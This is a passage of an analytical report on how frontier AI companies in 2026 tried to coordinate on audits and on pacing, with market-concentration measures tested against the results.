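Meta's signature was consistent with Zuckerberg's earlier position. According to Open Magazine, he said at the White House that the public had to be able to trust AI to do its job properly. Audits can help build that trust, but they don't tie one company's speed to another's, so the signatories in Gan's model would race as fast as before.

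The accord also probably required more change from Meta and SpaceXAI than from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators, and Altman had said that OpenAI would follow, so the accord required little new from them. The table shows the signatories' positions and their compute. The shares are those of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, and a dash means that the column does not apply.

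| Company | Share of compute | Safety chapter of the EU code, 2025 | Coordinated slowdown, September 2026 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | Signed | For | Signed |
| Google | 26% | Signed | For | Signed |
| Anthropic | 19% | Signed | For | Signed |
| Meta | 16% | Refused | Against | Signed |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | Signed | For | Signed |
| Nvidia | – | – | Against | Signed |

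### Meta reaches the frontier

In mid-October, Meta released two new models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. In Meta's own tests, they outperformed OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in areas such as coding and memory (Forlini, 2026, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*). Vals, an independent tester, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity. Meta planned to spend $145 billion on computing in 2026, about double its 2025 spending. In an interview that week, Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown.

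Forlini compares the problem to a chain's weakest link, because a slowdown that Meta ignored might amount to no slowdown at all. But the effect of Meta's refusal depended on how far behind it was. If Meta had been eighteen months behind, the others could have slowed down for a year and still led. Epoch AI's scores suggest that in April Meta was about two months behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. By October that lead had probably almost disappeared. Meta's refusal mattered more each month, although its stance had not changed since September.

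Talks continued among the others. In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would find it difficult to get all the frontier developers to agree.

### The delay and the waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, and OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. His first essay had asked developers and governments to coordinate. The second set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. A law would avoid two of the obstacles to a voluntary deal, because it would bind Meta and would not expose the companies to competition suits.

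Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

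Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland's group expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The two claims are about different effects, since six weeks may be long enough for a company to lose its place among close rivals and still make little difference to when AI becomes dangerous.

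The waiting period might do more. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei proposed for the law, would delay it by 126 days, well short of the extra year or two he hoped for in September. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delay would also be shorter if Anthropic waited and a rival just behind it did not.

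Olle Häggström, a long-standing critic of the AI race, found the offer absurdly small. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the driver's reduced speed from 50 to 85.

### A limit in search of a yardstick

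In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman also wrote that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, so their proposal for a common limit still relied partly on competition for safety.

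Such a limit needs a measure of capability. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which contains the same information.

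Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, which he admitted would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that the company's latest models score below 0.8. These are presumably losses rather than perplexities, since perplexity cannot fall below 1. Pachocki wanted developers to promise not to cross common limits until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

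Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which a full scheme would have to make up for. Loss describes only pretraining and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. He also thought a limit would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the saved compute for the later stage.

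Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* supports Kaplan's first point. It estimates that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving it would still be a much larger slowdown than Anthropic's delay, and an outsider progressing at normal speed would then close a six-month lead in about a year.

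Another option is to measure how developers work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how a company allocates its compute. Compute allocation is close to the measure in Zuckerberg's argument for serving people first. It is harder to verify from outside than a published score, so the embedded evaluators would probably have to check it.

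The dispute shows that companies can agree on an aim and still be far from a deal, because any measure they choose would restrict some developers more than others. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A cap at 10²⁶ operations would therefore not have affected most of Anthropic's models, but might have stopped a developer that needed more compute to reach the same capability.

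### What the measures would have predicted

The table gives the forecasts that someone would probably have made for both attempts in August 2026 from the figures then available. The companies agreed on safety teams and audits but not on a pace limit.

| Measure | Value before September 2026 | Forecast for audits | Forecast for a pace limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI, compute used | 2,220 | Agreement | Agreement |
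| HHI, compute owned | 1,240–1,380 | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| CR4, compute used | 90% | Agreement | Agreement |
| Compute-capable developers | 5 above 500,000 H100-equivalents | Possible | Possible, with monitoring |
| Maverick | Meta, which refused the EU code in 2025 | Doubtful | No agreement |
| Lead time | About 2 months without Meta, 5 with all five American developers | No forecast | Little effect without Meta |

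The Herfindahl index (HHI) correctly predicts only one of the two outcomes, whether it is calculated from compute used or compute owned. Based on compute used, it is above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, which suggests that both attempts should have succeeded. Based on compute owned, it is well below the threshold, which suggests trouble for both. An industry-wide index has the same value whatever the companies are trying to agree on, so it could not have predicted two different results. Perhaps the industry was concentrated enough for a shallow agreement but not for a deep one. The difference in depth would then explain the outcomes, and the episode would not test the index, which hardly changed.

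The four-firm concentration ratio (CR4) has the same problem, and it also treats the main opponent of an agreement as a likely member. The four largest users of compute were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but the four developers that supported a slowdown included SpaceXAI and not Meta. The CR4 of 90 percent therefore overstated support for an agreement. The actual supporters' coverage, 84 percent, still met the two-thirds condition suggested earlier for starting a pause, but they did not start one.

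A count of five compute-capable developers gives a more cautious forecast. Explicit cartels often have five members, but in laboratory markets five firms are too many for restraint without communication. This fits what happened fairly well, since the developers signed an explicit agreement on audits but none on pace, and only Anthropic announced a delay. But the count depends on the compute threshold. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if training achieved a third of that, 100,000 chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. OpenAI had 17 times that many chips at the end of 2025. If McCandlish is right, a single training run needs far less compute than most estimates assumed, and probably more than five organisations could make one. Experiments and failed runs add a great deal to the compute a developer needs, so the true count is somewhere between five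 and that larger number.

Looking for a maverick gave the best forecast of the pace limit's failure. Meta had refused the EU's code of practice in July 2025, more than a year before it rejected the slowdown, so a forecaster could have identified it in advance. But a forecaster might well have picked SpaceXAI instead, because it was the smallest of the five, which in cartel theory gives it the most to gain by cheating, and Musk had stayed out of earlier calls. Yet Musk endorsed the essay within an hour or so. The maverick measure also gave a poor forecast for audits, because Meta signed the accord, which suggests that whether a firm is a maverick depends on what the agreement asks of it.

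Lead time did not help forecast whether developers would agree on audits. Audits do not slow anyone down, so it hardly matters how close the outsiders are. The short lead suggested that a pace limit without Meta would achieve little, because Meta was too close behind. Lead time could not have predicted that Meta would refuse, but it explains why the refusal was so damaging. Amodei's essay and Anthropic's safety policy both make restraint depend on the size of a lead, so lead time is also part of how at least one of the companies decides whether to hold back.

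Some evidence supports the theory that pairs of similar firms coordinate most easily. The clearest exchanges of the autumn were between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, and OpenAI followed. OpenAI published its loss figures, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. Kaplan said he was "responding in kind". These steps demanded less of the companies than a limit on pace would have, and exchanging information was also the kind of coordination that faced the least legal and White House resistance.

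### Other explanations

Government pressure explains the pattern at least as well as any measure of the market. The White House wanted audits and opposed a slowdown, and the companies agreed on audits but not on a slowdown. The administration's preferences alone would have predicted both results. The June withdrawal had shown what Washington could do to a company's products, and members of Congress were demanding action before the November elections. Meta refused a safety code from Brussels but accepted commitments from Washington a year later, though the terms also differed.

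Public incidents help explain the timing. Concentration was much the same in May and September, but by September the Hugging Face attack had occurred and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about threats to humanity. The nuclear industry likewise founded INPO after the Three Mile Island accident. However, incidents do not explain why Meta, which saw the same events, was unmoved.

Share sales could have encouraged either racing or restraint, so they do little to explain either. Fudan University notes that Anthropic's June warning came days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. A reputation for caution might appeal to regulators and some investors. After the November delay, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. But a company about to sell shares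 also has reasons to show fast growth, and OpenAI put off its own sale on the day Altman endorsed the essay.

Competition law may also have been enough to stop a pace limit, whatever Meta did. The four supporters were sued within a week, and a signed limit would have given the plaintiffs the proof of an agreement that they lacked.

This episode alone cannot show which of these causes mattered, because the agreement on audits was shallow, legally safe, acceptable to Meta and backed by the White House, while a limit on pace was none of these. A change in only one cause would help separate them. If Congress granted an antitrust exemption and the four supporters still did not sign a limit, the legal explanation would become weaker relative to those based on depth and Meta. If Meta fell well behind again and the four then signed, the lead-time explanation would gain support.

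The accord's members have yet to show whether they will keep it. Their first test is the 31 December deadline for hiring an outside auditor. Meta and SpaceXAI are the companies to watch because they probably have the most to change.
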